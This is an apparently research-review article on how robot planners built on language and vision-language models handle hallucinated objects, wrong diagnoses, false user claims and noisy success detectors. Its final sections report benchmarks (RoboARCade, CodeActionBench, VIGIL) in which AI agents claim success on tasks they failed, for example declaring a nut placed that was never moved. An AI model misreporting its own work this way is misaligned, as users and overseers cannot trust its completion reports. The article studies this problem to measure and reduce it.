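Naming the objects worked well for distractors but left many errors in contradictory scenes. It also requires a reliable list of absent objects. A program can make this list from a text prompt by comparing names, but a robot would have to rely on its detector.

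Giving a model both an image and a text list also helped somewhat. In a small test with distractors, three vision-language models mentioned 32% to 47% of the absent objects when given only the image, 30% to 41% with only the text, and 24% to 36% with both.

The study treats the list as complete, so it counts every unlisted object as an error. With a real robot, the washing machine may exist and the detector may have missed it. A planner that refused every task with an unlisted object would do well in this study, but with ViLD's recall it would often refuse possible tasks. The study also stops at the goals, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations would lead to a wrong movement.

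### A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong recovery

A vision-language model can also describe the scene wrongly when a planner queries it about why a step failed. The system in *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) prompts a vision-language model for several explanations after a skill fails, and a language model condenses them into one for the planner.

In one simulated kitchen, a robot looking for an apple could not open the microwave because a kettle stood in front of it. Three of the five explanations gave the kettle as the cause, one gave a cabinet door, and one was inconclusive. The summary gave the cabinet door, so the robot worked on the cabinet and never moved the kettle. Most of the visual evidence was right, so the error came from the step that combined it.

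In another case, the robot could not put a red cube on a crate because a yellow cube was in the way. None of the explanations identified the yellow cube as the obstacle. They mentioned that the robot was holding the red cube, and the summary gave this as the most probable reason for the failure. The robot had to hold the cube in order to place it, so the planner could not use this diagnosis to correct the plan. A limit on the length of the model's answers cut many of them short, which may have contributed to the wrong diagnosis.

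Skreta and colleagues also measured how often such diagnoses were right, in five runs on each of two tasks. In the kitchen task, GPT-4V gave the correct reason 83% of the time. Qwen-VL, using images in which another program had outlined the objects, did so 50% of the time. In a task with a blocked cabinet, GPT-4V was correct 100% of the time and Qwen-VL 67%. The summary was right every time with either model, so errors like the one about the kettle may be uncommon, although five runs are too few to tell. Visual feedback helped overall, as the full system completed 86% of its runs on eight tasks, compared with 37.5% without the vision-language model.

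Newer evidence suggests that a diagnosis may be of little use if the model controlling the arm can't act on it. In *Spotter* (2026), the simulator stopped the robot whenever a grasp failed. A vision-language model was told of the failure, looked at the camera views and wrote advice, which became the next instruction. Three attempts with this advice corrected only slightly more failed grasps than three plain retries that started just before the error. The comparison slightly favours the retries, because they began before the failed grasp had disturbed anything. It also doesn't show whether the advice was bad or the arm's controller couldn't follow good advice.

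### When people name objects that aren't there

People can introduce phantom objects too, by asking for something that isn't there. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models photographs from robot datasets, along with instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated. Of the 6,069 instructions, 1,250 named an object absent from the scene, such as a rubber duck. On average, the models declined these or asked for clarification 41.3% of the time. They did worse on every other type of instruction, including those that assumed an object was in the wrong state, such as a request to turn off a monitor that was already off.

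Across all types, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 39.0% of the instructions, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, declined 16.5%. Yeke and colleagues used another model to sort the cases where GPT-5.4 should have declined but didn't. GPT-5.4 had invented a target in 430 cases and had treated a doubtful one as clearly visible in 702. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 decline less often, which is consistent with the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in contradictory scenes.

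A prompt that explained when to decline, with examples, raised Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. So the models can often recognise the problem when told to look for it. But the benchmark contains only instructions that a model should decline, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. The result doesn't show how many ordinary requests the prompt would make a robot refuse.

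A single photograph also can't show that a house contains no rubber duck. *VLN-NF* (2026) therefore requires a simulated robot to explore the area named in its instructions before it reports that an object is not there. Instructions to find an absent object can cause a robot to settle on a similar one or keep searching indefinitely.

If the planner's instruction names an object that isn't there, the action model that moves the arm may not catch the mistake. In one example, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood. The arm followed almost the same path when the bottle was there but the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. The model had apparently learned a movement that depended little on the words.

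Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight action models on tasks with a false premise, such as a reference to an absent object, and compared each attempt with the same model's attempt at the original, valid task. The false premise lowered completion of the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points, depending on the model. This drop is weak evidence of caution, because in the failed attempts the arm often still approached the original object. Its first 20 actions also tended to resemble those of the valid attempt, though two attempts from the same starting position may look alike that early anyway. Telling the models to check the premises first did not reliably help, and some models then did worse on valid tasks. Prompting may therefore work better for a planner than for the action model below it.

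### Wrong answers and corrections from people

Many systems take what a person tells them as fact. *Inner Monologue* does this with the object lists in its kitchen experiments. FEIJOA likewise adds a person's answer to the planner's context as the result of a tool call.

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) lets a user's correction change the robot's objective. The robot chooses movements that minimise a cost, and a learned model turns a sentence such as "go to the left of the bottle" into an additional cost. If the sentence sets an intermediate goal, the robot suspends its original task until it gets there. If it sets a constraint, such as staying away from an object, the constraint remains in force. One correction fixed 81% of the cases in which the planner had failed, and a second raised this to 93%. The method assumes that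 the user can see the scene and knows the task. A mistaken user could send the robot to the wrong place or leave it with a constraint that makes the task harder, but the experiments did not test this.

Few experiments deliberately give a robot wrong information from a person. In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that research on spoken or written corrections usually doesn't test whether a robot should trust those corrections. Their own test uses ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation. Early in a task, a simulated user says where an object is. The researchers created a true and a false version of each claim, in three wordings, for 972 claims in total.

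A robot that always accepts the claim is right 50% of the time, because half of the claims are false. Checking that the robot can reach the named place doesn't improve accuracy, since it can reach the place whether the claim is true or false. Looking inside lets the robot judge every claim correctly. When the user says that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. This perfect score depends on the simulator always returning a complete and correct list of what is there.

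General knowledge of where objects usually are was also a fairly good guide. Counts of object locations in the training tasks were enough to identify the true claim in 84% of pairs in one set of tasks and 90% in another. But a robot that relied only on these counts would reject a true claim about an object in an unusual place, which is when a person's help is most useful.

The false claims did little damage. The robot completed every task under every method, and on one of the two sets of tasks, accepting every claim took about as many actions and questions as checking selectively. This makes sense for claims about location, because a robot that believes a false one goes to the wrong cabinet, sees that the object isn't there and keeps searching. It might not recover so easily if its detector reported a saltshaker in that cabinet when there was none.

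The study used fixed rules instead of a language model, so it doesn't show whether a language-model planner would believe the person or the evidence. Chatbot researchers call uncritical agreement with a user's false claim sycophancy, and some of their studies include questions about images. But Cheng and colleagues point out that these tests mostly score an answer to a fixed question, whereas a robot can go and check the scene.

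A person's false report that a step has succeeded could do more harm than a wrong location, because it gives the robot no reason to look again. None of the experiments above measured this. The many unclear videos in Chen's labelling showed that people find such judgements difficult, so a user who had to answer yes or no would sometimes guess.

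## Which does more harm, a missed failure or a false alarm?

In June 2026, Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind corrupted the success detector of a simulated robot and measured how many tasks the robot still completed. Missed failures (false successes) did more harm than false alarms (false failures). This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the ranking depends on how the test worked. The detector checked each command repeatedly, and its errors were independent from one check to the next. If a false alarm instead recurred at every check, it could stop a task that was going well.

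### The DeepMind experiment

The robot was a simulated ALOHA, which has two arms and works at a table. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, was the planner and issued one short command at a time, such as "put the banana in the bowl". A separate action model moved the arms. While they moved, the success detector repeatedly checked whether the command was complete. If it returned "no", the arms kept working on the same command. If it returned "yes", the planner looked at the scene again and issued the next command.

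The detector was also a vision-language model, and it received data from the simulator on which objects were touching. Under the rules in its prompt, an object counted as picked up only if it touched the gripper and not the table. An object counted as being in a container only if it touched the container and not the gripper, so a banana still held above the bowl would not count.

Before adding errors, Hu and colleagues compared this detector with two other ways of returning control to the planner.

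| When the planner regains control | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the detector reports success | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Every 8 seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| After the time the planner forecast | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

Each figure is the percentage of trials completed across five tasks, with 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial. The reasoning tasks used indirect instructions, such as a request to put the sourest fruit in the bowl. The detector helped most on these and made little difference to short tasks, which need only one command. Its gain on long tasks is doubtful, because another table in the study gives 58.2% for what appears to be the same 8-second setup. Even an accurate detector therefore added at most about eight points over a timer alone.

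Hu and colleagues injected false successes and false failures at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, the errors did no harm. At the higher rates, false successes cut performance sharply, while false failures reduced it moderately. They concluded that a success detector remains a good way to decide when to return control, as long as its error rate is moderate.

Among the detectors tested on recordings, Guardian accepted 24% of failures as successes, which is between the harmless rate and the first harmful one. GPT-5 accepted 10% of failures but rejected 34% of successes, so its errors were mostly false alarms, which do less harm. These rates are only loosely comparable with the DeepMind detector's, because Guardian and GPT-5 gave one verdict on each finished attempt, while the DeepMind detector also had to judge arms in the middle of a movement.

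A small test on a real ALOHA robot suggests that a detector can still be useful without access to the simulator. The robot had to place fruit on plates of the matching colour, and its detector received no contact information. The system with the detector placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, compared with 9 of 15 for a simpler system that used a timer. The two systems also differed in their memory, reasoning and scene descriptions, so the detector may not explain the gap.

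### Why false successes did more harm

After a missed failure, the robot continues with steps that depend on the failed one. Suppose a robot has to put a detergent tablet in a dishwasher, close the door and start the machine. The tablet falls on the floor, but the detector reports success. The robot then closes the door and starts the machine without trouble, and nobody finds the error until the dishes come out dirty. If the detector instead reports a failure when the tablet is in place, the robot fetches a second tablet. That wastes a tablet and perhaps half a minute, but the dishes get clean.

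A false success does more harm the longer it goes undetected. Sometimes the next step fails immediately, and the mistake does little harm. In other cases, later steps succeed and make the mistake harder to undo, as starting the dishwasher does.

A false alarm can make the robot repeat a finished step or undo it, as when it drops a can to grasp it again. It can also make the robot replan around a fault that doesn't exist. If the planner asks a vision-language model why the step failed, as in *REPLAN*, any cause the model gives will be wrong, and the robot may move objects that were never in the way.

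These mechanisms make the DeepMind ranking plausible, but repeated checking probably contributed as well. A single false success ends a command early, and the detector can make that error at every check before the command is complete. A false failure matters only after completion, when it just delays the robot until the next check. The table below gives the calculation for a hypothetical command that needs five checks before it is complete.

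| Error rate per check | Commands ended too early by a false success | Average extra checks caused by false failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 83% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.0 |

The middle column is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, where p is the error rate, and the last column is p ÷ (1 − p). At 50%, false successes would interrupt almost every command, while false failures would keep the arms working for one extra check on average. The same error rate per check can therefore lead to different numbers of harmful errors.

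An early interruption isn't always harmful, though. When Hu and colleagues used a timer and shortened its interval, performance generally improved, because the planner could correct the arms more often. The harm from a false success more likely comes from the planner's next command. If the planner treats the banana as already in the bowl, it may issue the command to pick up the mug while the banana is still in the gripper. But this planner also received a new image and a description of which objects were touching, so it could often detect that the banana wasn't in the bowl and repeat the command. That may be why a 10% error rate did no harm even though it would have interrupted many commands.

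The test may also understate the harm of false successes in ordinary use. In the study's control loop, the planner keeps issuing commands until the simulator ends the episode, so the robot can try again after a false success on the last step. A household robot that used the same feedback to decide when to stop would leave the task unfinished. Also, in most of the five long tasks, the steps hardly depend on each other. If the banana isn't in the bowl, the robot can still put the mug on the plate. When steps do depend on each other, a false success can block the later ones. For example, a robot can't put anything in a drawer that was wrongly reported as open.

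On the other hand, the study counts completed tasks, so it misses much of the harm from false failures. A robot that repeats a finished step and completes the task after 110 seconds scores the same as one that takes 40. Hu and colleagues also assumed that the planner's response time didn't matter, which leaves out the delay from false successes, since each one triggers another call to the planner. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), which describes a planner based on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, each call takes 2.9 seconds.

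### Missing reports and false reports

*IndoorR2X* (2026), a second experiment with a language-model planner, found a similar asymmetry. It simulated teams of three robots in 85 indoor scenes, with GPT-4.1 planning for the whole team. Security cameras reported object positions, and connected devices reported whether they were on or off.

The robots completed 92% of episodes when all reports were correct, and the rate stayed at 92% when the researchers deleted every object detection from the security cameras. The robots travelled further without those detections because they had to search for the objects themselves. In a separate comparison, a team with no outside sensors also completed 92% and travelled 99 metres per scene instead of 88.

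The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of wrong status reports. If the task is to turn everything off and the planner is told that a lamp is off when it is on, the planner leaves out the step of turning it off, and nothing then prompts a robot to visit the lamp. Unlike a missing report, a false report that something is done leaves no gap for the planner to see and fill.

This resembles the difference between a false failure and a false success, but the experiment didn't test exactly that. It grouped all wrong status reports together, although reporting a lamp as on when it is off should cause only an unnecessary trip. Late reports did less damage than false ones. With a ten-step delay, the success rate fell to 87% because some plans relied on conditions that had changed.

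Replanning can also create a false success. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) describes a run in which the route-planning software reported that all the robots had arrived, while one was still at its starting position. An earlier replan had removed that robot from the list used to check arrivals, so the report was correct only for the robots still on the list, not for the original request. A false failure that triggers an unnecessary replan could lead to a false success in the same way.

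### When a false failure repeats

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector errors in their study were independent from one check to the next, so a detector that wrongly answered "no" 30% of the time had a 70% chance of being right at the next check, even if nothing in the scene had changed. Real detectors often repeat the same error, because a blocked view usually stays blocked.

Suppose a robot's detector judges each step once, after the skill has ended, and wrongly reports failure for 5% of successful steps. If the errors are independent, the robot repeats 5% of its steps, then repeats 5% of those again, and so on. This adds an average of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.05, extra attempts per step, which is hardly noticeable.

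If the error recurs from the same view, the robot repeats the step until it reaches its retry limit. The robot in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* retracts its arm after a failed attempt, detects the objects again and requests a new plan, at most twice. With that limit, an error that recurred on every retry would add 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 attempts per step, compared with 0.50 under a limit of ten.

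The average number of attempts is not the main problem. The table below uses the limit of two and assumes that every attempt really succeeds and that the robot gives up on a step after three failure reports. The first column gives the chance that a false failure is followed by another one.

| Chance that the error repeats | Extra attempts per step | Steps abandoned although they worked | Ten-step tasks with at least one abandoned step |
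|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.05 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.08 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 4.1% | 34% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 5.0% | 40% |

From the first row to the last, the number of extra attempts only doubles, but the share of abandoned steps rises 400-fold. A limit of two retries makes false failures almost harmless when errors are independent, but when errors persist, the robot gives up on a step that succeeded on every attempt in four out of ten long tasks. The last column assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated.

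In the DeepMind system, a persistent false failure would keep the arms working on a finished command. Unless something else interrupted them, they could use up the rest of the two minutes without starting the next command. The experiment couldn't show this because it generated each error independently. A persistent false success would also do more harm than an independent one, since repeating the command would produce the same wrong verdict. We can't tell from the published results which persistent error would do more harm.

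Frequent checks limit the harm from a missed fault only if a later check can catch it. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) describes a system that works out the spatial relations between objects about every 150 milliseconds and looks for departures from the expected sequence. According to the paper, a missed fault mainly delays detection, and a false alarm mainly wastes the time it takes to stop and replan. If each check independently had a 20% chance of missing a fault, the system would miss the same fault six times in a row, or for about a second, only once in about 16,000 cases. But if the camera can't see the fault, all six checks will miss it.

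Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. At an independent error rate of 1% per check, a system that checks this often would raise at least one false alarm in nearly half of all ten-second movements. False alarms accumulate here because a report of failure stops the robot, whereas in the DeepMind case false successes accumulated because a report of success ended the command. In a loop that checks repeatedly, errors accumulate in whichever verdict triggers a change. If errors are independent, the next check usually corrects an error in the other direction.

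### Retry loops in an earlier system

Robots can get stuck in retry loops even when every failure report is correct. *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024) presents BrainBody-LLM, a planner made of two language models. One divides a task into steps and the other turns each step into a command. If a command fails, the first model receives the simulator's error message and writes a new plan from that step onwards.

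On ten simulated household tasks, the system using GPT-4 completed 54% of runs when it received error messages and 38% when it didn't. But Bhat and colleagues warned that the system could oscillate. If a command was valid in form but physically impossible, the planner could propose the same plan again, receive the same error and use up several feedback loops. Results improved as they raised the limit on these loops to three, then levelled off. The researchers let the second model skip a step when no available command matched it, partly to prevent such repetition.

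The error messages came from the simulator and the system used no camera, so these loops are not evidence about false failures. They do suggest that a false failure would be harder to escape. A better planner could find a way around a real obstacle, but after a false failure there is no obstacle to get around, so no new plan can end the loop unless the detector stops reporting a failure.

The retry limit in BrainBody-LLM also shows how false alarms could leave a robot unable to recover from real failures. The published algorithm counts feedback loops over the whole task and doesn't reset the count after each step. Once the robot reaches the limit, it moves on to the next step after any failure. With a limit of three, one persistent false alarm would use up every retry. The robot would then be right to move on, because the step had worked, but it would also move on after every real failure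 in the rest of the task, as if it hadn't detected them. A separate limit for each step avoids this but allows more retries in total.

### Errors that a second look corrects

How much a replan helps depends on whether the next observation is right. In *REAP* (October 2026), Swoboda and Geffner tested this with a planner that uses no language model. It searches through sequences of symbolic actions, such as picking up an object and putting it in a cell of a grid. A neural network estimates which actions are promising, and a motion planner checks whether the arm can carry them out. The researchers ran the planner with full search and in a greedy version that always takes the best-scoring action.

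The simulated table had 70 cells, each 40 mm wide, and the robot had to grasp one cylinder among many, often after moving others out of the way. To disturb the execution, Swoboda and Geffner made the robot misread whether a cell was occupied, made grasps fail, or moved cylinders slightly off target as the robot put them down. If the observed state differed from the expected one, the robot replanned once.

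| Disturbance | Size | Finished without replanning (search / greedy) | Recovered after one replan (search / greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread cells | 1% | 86.8% / 83.0% | 100% / 91.1% |
| | 2% | 85.7% / 87.2% | 100% / 97.1% |
| | 5% | 80.8% / 79.2% | 100% / 94.5% |
| Failed grasps | 2% | 89.5% / 84.0% | 100% / 95.2% |
| | 5% | 86.4% / 84.0% | 97.4% / 95.2% |
| | 10% | 75.3% / 77.9% | 91.5% / 84.5% |
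| Placement drift | 2 mm | 85.4% / 81.6% | 54.8% / 60.4% |
| | 5 mm | 71.5% / 73.4% | 14.6% / 18.8% |
| | 10 mm | 52.4% / 50.8% | 6.6% / 7.8% |

The last column counts only episodes in which the robot replanned. One replan recovered 91% to 100% of these when the robot had misread cells, but only 7% to 19% when cylinders had drifted by 5 or 10 mm. (These sizes are standard deviations, so individual cylinders could land closer or further away.)

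Swoboda and Geffner explain the difference by how long each problem lasts. A misread cell is a temporary error. The next observation is usually correct, and a plan based on that observation is as good as the original. Drift persists because the cylinder really is a few millimetres from the centre of its cell. The grid can't represent that offset, so the new plan often fails in the same way.

Drift is a physical error, so the 7% to 19% doesn't measure recovery from wrong feedback. Only the results for misread cells measure that, and those errors were random and temporary, like the ones in the DeepMind experiment. A miscalibrated camera that always placed a cylinder 5 mm to the left might have effects closer to those of drift, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test false reports about whether a grasp had worked, since the failed grasps were real failures.

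The results for misread cells may also look better than they should. At an error rate of 5%, the robot would misread on average three or four of the 70 cells in each observation, and almost every observation would contain at least one error. Yet about 80% of episodes finished without a replan. Either the robot rarely compared the whole table with its expectations, or most misread cells didn't count as a difference.

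### Tasks that could reverse the ranking

The tasks in the DeepMind experiment consisted of moving small objects between plates, bowls and cups. A second attempt at such a step rarely does lasting damage. The ranking could reverse in tasks where repeating a step is worse than leaving it out:

- **Adding or dispensing something.** If a robot wrongly concludes that it has salted the soup, someone can add salt at the table. If it wrongly concludes that it hasn't, it salts the soup twice. With medicine, a second dose may be more dangerous than a missed one, depending on the drug.
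- **Cutting, drilling or gluing.** A robot that cuts a board to length and gets a false report of failure may cut it again, and the board is then too short.
- **Delicate arrangements.** Trying again to place the top block of a tower, or to seat a part that is already in place, can destroy work that no later step would have touched.
- **Tasks with a reliable final inspection.** If a person checks every box before it leaves a warehouse, a false success costs one correction, while false failures slow down the whole line.

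Tight time limits also make false failures worse, because a task can fail through delay alone.

The total harm from each kind of error depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does each time. With the skill that succeeds 90% of the time in the earlier example, 4.5% of steps produce a false failure and 2% a false success, so false successes do more harm overall only if each one is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false failure. For a skill that works half the time, false successes are four times as common as false failures, so they do more harm unless each false failure is over four times as harmful. The same detector could therefore need a stricter threshold for reporting success on an unreliable grasp than on a reliable one, and a more lenient threshold wherever the robot can't safely repeat the step.

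## How often do robot agents report success on tasks they failed?

In two benchmarks from 2026, robot agents reported success on 1% to 87% of the attempts they failed. The agent at 1% ran out of budget before it could report anything in 69 of its 75 attempts. The agent at 87% reached its goal in a quarter of its episodes but filed a report in 92% of them. A rate of false claims is therefore hard to interpret unless you know how often the agent made any claim and how hard the tasks were.

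### The agent as its own success detector

Li and colleagues place *Inner Monologue*, with its separate success detector, near one end of a range of designs. At the other end, the model writes a whole program, which can contain its own checks. In many 2026 systems, the model commands the arm directly, without a separate detector or ready-made skills. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated arm and gave the model images of the scene and force readings from the gripper after every movement.

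Such a loop has no signal for success or failure, so the model has to decide when to stop. A completion claim (a statement that the task is done) is a false success if the task is unfinished. The claim also ends the episode, so no later step can expose the mistake.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes two agents, one running on Gemini 4 and the other on a DeepSeek model, whose task was to sit on a couch. Each issued a sit command, declared itself seated and stopped. Both attempts failed a hidden check, though the check doesn't show which pose or contact condition they missed.

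A benchmark can count false claims of success only if the agent has to report whether it succeeded without seeing the true result. Some benchmarks don't collect these reports. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could only move the arm or give up, and the simulator alone determined success. Bai and colleagues do record agents' claims, and *LEAF* (2026) tests whether agents notice and fix their own failures.

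### Ending early and moving on early

In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 22 simulated tasks with five starting arrangements each, or 110 trials for each combination of agent and camera interface. The tasks divide into subtasks. To set up a machine that copies DNA, for example, the robot has to place a plate, close the lid, secure the latch and turn a knob. They told each agent that ending the episode was final, that it would get no feedback beforehand, and that it should check the scene first.

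The agents wrongly claimed success on from 24% (GPT-6 Astra) to 39% (Claude Opus 5) of the subtasks they attempted. In one trial, Claude Fable 5.1 said a nut was lying flat around the base of its peg, although it had never placed the nut there.

These figures combine two mistakes, which the table separates. An agent can end the episode too early, or it can leave one subtask unfinished and start another. Each percentage is the share of wrong decisions among all decisions of that kind, excluding trials that ran out of budget or in which the agent reported that it couldn't finish.

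| Agent | Interface | Subtasks completed | Ended the episode as complete, but it wasn't | Moved on from a subtask that wasn't done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | VIA | 14.0% | 15 of 24 (63%) | 58 of 77 (75%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | VIA | 30.3% | 34 of 57 (60%) | 37 of 73 (51%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | RGBD | 36.8% | 24 of 53 (45%) | 56 of 95 (59%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | VIA | 43.6% | 26 of 64 (41%) | 24 of 75 (32%) |
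| GPT-6 Astra | RGBD | 48.3% | 25 of 66 (38%) | 70 of 118 (59%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | VIA | 49.8% | 20 of 60 (33%) | 50 of 105 (48%) |

Even the best combination was wrong in a third of the cases where it declared the whole task finished. Astra was more careful about ending an episode than about moving on, which makes some sense because only the ending is final. The last column may overstate the problem, because an agent that deliberately left a difficult part for later would presumably count as wrong even though it hadn't claimed anything.

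The RGBD interface gives the agent colour and depth images from several cameras. The VIA interface combines the camera views into a 3D workspace, where the agent can change its viewpoint and preview the gripper's position before moving. With VIA, both agents wrongly ended episodes less often, but only by four or five percentage points. Their error rates in moving on fell more, from 59% to 32% for Fable and from 59% to 48% for Astra. VIA cost 67% more per trial for Fable and more than twice as much for Astra.

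One likely reason is that height is hard to judge from above. The guide that agents receive with VIA warns that, in most camera views, an object 5 cm above the table and one resting on it differ by only a few pixels. It points them to two nearly horizontal views that show height directly. But the interfaces also differ in how the agent moves the arm, so better views may explain only part of the improvement.

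Some of the false claims may involve barely visible errors. In one assembly task, a beam has to be within 0.6 mm of its correct sideways position, so an agent that leaves it a millimetre off has failed.

### What agents claim after a failure

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that controlled a simulated two-armed robot through commands and short programs, on 25 tasks such as stacking blocks and opening a microwave. The agents received colour images, the robot's state and contact signals, which show that a finger is touching something but not what it is touching. To stop, an agent called "done" and stated, yes or no, whether it had succeeded. A hidden program then checked the result.

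A configuration is a model plus its harness, the software that passes it images and runs its commands. Each configuration made three attempts at each task, 75 in total. Lyu and colleagues call a claim of success on a failed attempt an overclaim and a claim of failure on a successful attempt an underclaim.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
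|---|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts** | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Underclaims | 1 (1.8%) | 0 | 1 (2.9%) |
| **Failed attempts** | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Overclaims | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Correct claims of failure | 14 (70.0%) | 14 (36.8%) | 12 (29.3%) |
| No claim | 3 (15.0%) | 11 (28.9%) | 18 (43.9%) |

Across all nine configurations, there were 74 overclaims and only two underclaims. Agents may have mistaken a success for a failure more often than that, because an agent that thinks it has failed can keep trying until its budget runs out, without ever making a claim. Four successful Opus attempts ended at a limit without a claim.

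All the attempts without a claim in the table ended at a limit on tool calls or simulated time. Among failed attempts that ended with a claim, Opus 5 overclaimed 48% of the time in both Claude Code (11 of 23) and the reference harness (13 of 27), and Astra 18% of the time (3 of 17). Among all failed attempts, Opus 5's rate is lower in Claude Code than in the reference harness, 26.8% against 34.2%, because it ran out of budget more often in Claude Code.

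Astra's rate is very uncertain because there were so few failures. A 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 20 runs from about 3% to 38%, and repeated attempts at the same scene probably make the uncertainty larger.

### Carrying on after the goal is met

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both false claims and the failure to stop. Its benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. Some tasks only require the agent to click on a named object, while others require it to find, open or move something. The agent sees one first-person image per step and gets no signal about whether an action worked. It must file a report within a step limit that ranges from 5 to 40. The table shows five of the ten models the study analysed in detail, most of them older than those in the other two benchmarks.

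| Model | Episodes with goal reached | False reports of success | As a share of episodes with goal not reached | Goal reached, but no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 225 | 53% | 4 of 577 (0.7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 467 | 165 | 31% | 72 of 467 (15%) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 49 | 8% | 201 of 399 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 302 | 43% | 4 of 292 (1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 650 | 87% | 15 of 252 (6%) |

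InternVL3.5-38B made the fewest false reports of success, but it reported anything at all in only 28% of episodes. In half of the episodes where it reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps, mostly moving around the house. Chen and colleagues calculated that adding a report of success at the end of every episode would have raised its score from 17.4% to 29.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem and would have scored lower under that rule.

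In 65% to 88% of the false reports of success in VIGIL, depending on the model, the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had moved no closer to the target and had changed nothing relevant. The model may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a default way to end the episode, but the study's results don't show which.

Misreading the image is part of the problem. In one group of tasks, the agent only had to look at an object and report whether it was open or closed, or on or off. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 73.6% of these episodes with the object in view, but only 45.6% with the correct answer as well. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 95.2% and 90.4%.

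Chen and colleagues also told the agents after each action whether something had blocked their path or the object was out of reach. Gemini then reached 13.9 percentage points more of its goals and correctly reported nearly all of them. The extra feedback made Claude Sonnet 4 report less often without making it much better at recognising success. Its false reports, including wrong answers about an object's state, fell by 23 points, but its share of episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points and its score rose by less than one point.

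### The same errors under different denominators

RoboARCade's range of 24% to 39% is not directly comparable to CodeActionBench's 15% to 34%, because the first is a share of attempted subtasks and the second a share of failed attempts. RoboARCade is also inconsistent about the denominator, since one figure caption describes Astra's 24% as a share of the subtasks it did not succeed at. Astra failed roughly 42% to 46% of the subtasks it attempted with VIA, so false claims on 24% of attempted subtasks would be more than half of its failures rather than 24%.

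The recalculated CodeActionBench results show how much the choice of denominator can change a ranking. In the last column, the denominator is the number of explicit claims, whether of success or failure.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Overclaims | Share of failed attempts | Share of all attempts | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 73.3% | 3 | 15.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
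| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 49.3% | 13 | 34.2% | 17.3% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, reference harness | 20.0% | 19 | 31.7% | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reference harness | 16.0% | 9 | 14.3% | 12.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reference harness | 2.7% | 1 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 20.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's claims of success were false about ten times as often as Astra's (9 of 21 against 3 of 72). As a share of failed attempts, the two models' false claims were similar (9 of 63 against 3 of 20), because Sol reached a limit in 54 of its 75 attempts and made no claim in any of them. Those attempts count as failures but add no false claims.

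The rate of false claims can rise or fall depending on the denominator. On five RoboARCade tasks, Sharma and colleagues had Astra write advice for itself from earlier attempts and revise it after seeing graded results. Solved trials rose from 19 to 32 out of 50, while trials that ended in a false claim of success barely changed, from 12 to 13. False claims therefore rose from 39% to 72% of failed trials but fell from 39% to 29% of all claims of success, assuming that Astra claimed success in every solved trial.

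A user whose robot has just reported success needs to know what share of such reports are false. For comparing how well agents detect their own failures, a better measure is the share of failed attempts that the agent reported as successes.

Even with matching denominators, results would still differ between benchmarks. When Astra declared a whole task complete, it was wrong in 20 of 60 cases in RoboARCade with VIA, but in only 3 of 57 in CodeActionBench. The model is the same, so the sixfold difference must come mainly from the tasks, the interface and the strictness of the scoring.

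### Do stronger models make fewer false claims?

When a stronger model reports that it has completed a task, the report is more likely to be true. In RoboARCade, agents that completed more subtasks ended a smaller share of their episodes wrongly, from 63% for Sol down to 33% for Astra with VIA. As with separate detectors, though, a higher success rate makes reports of success more reliable even if the agent is no better at judging whether it succeeded.

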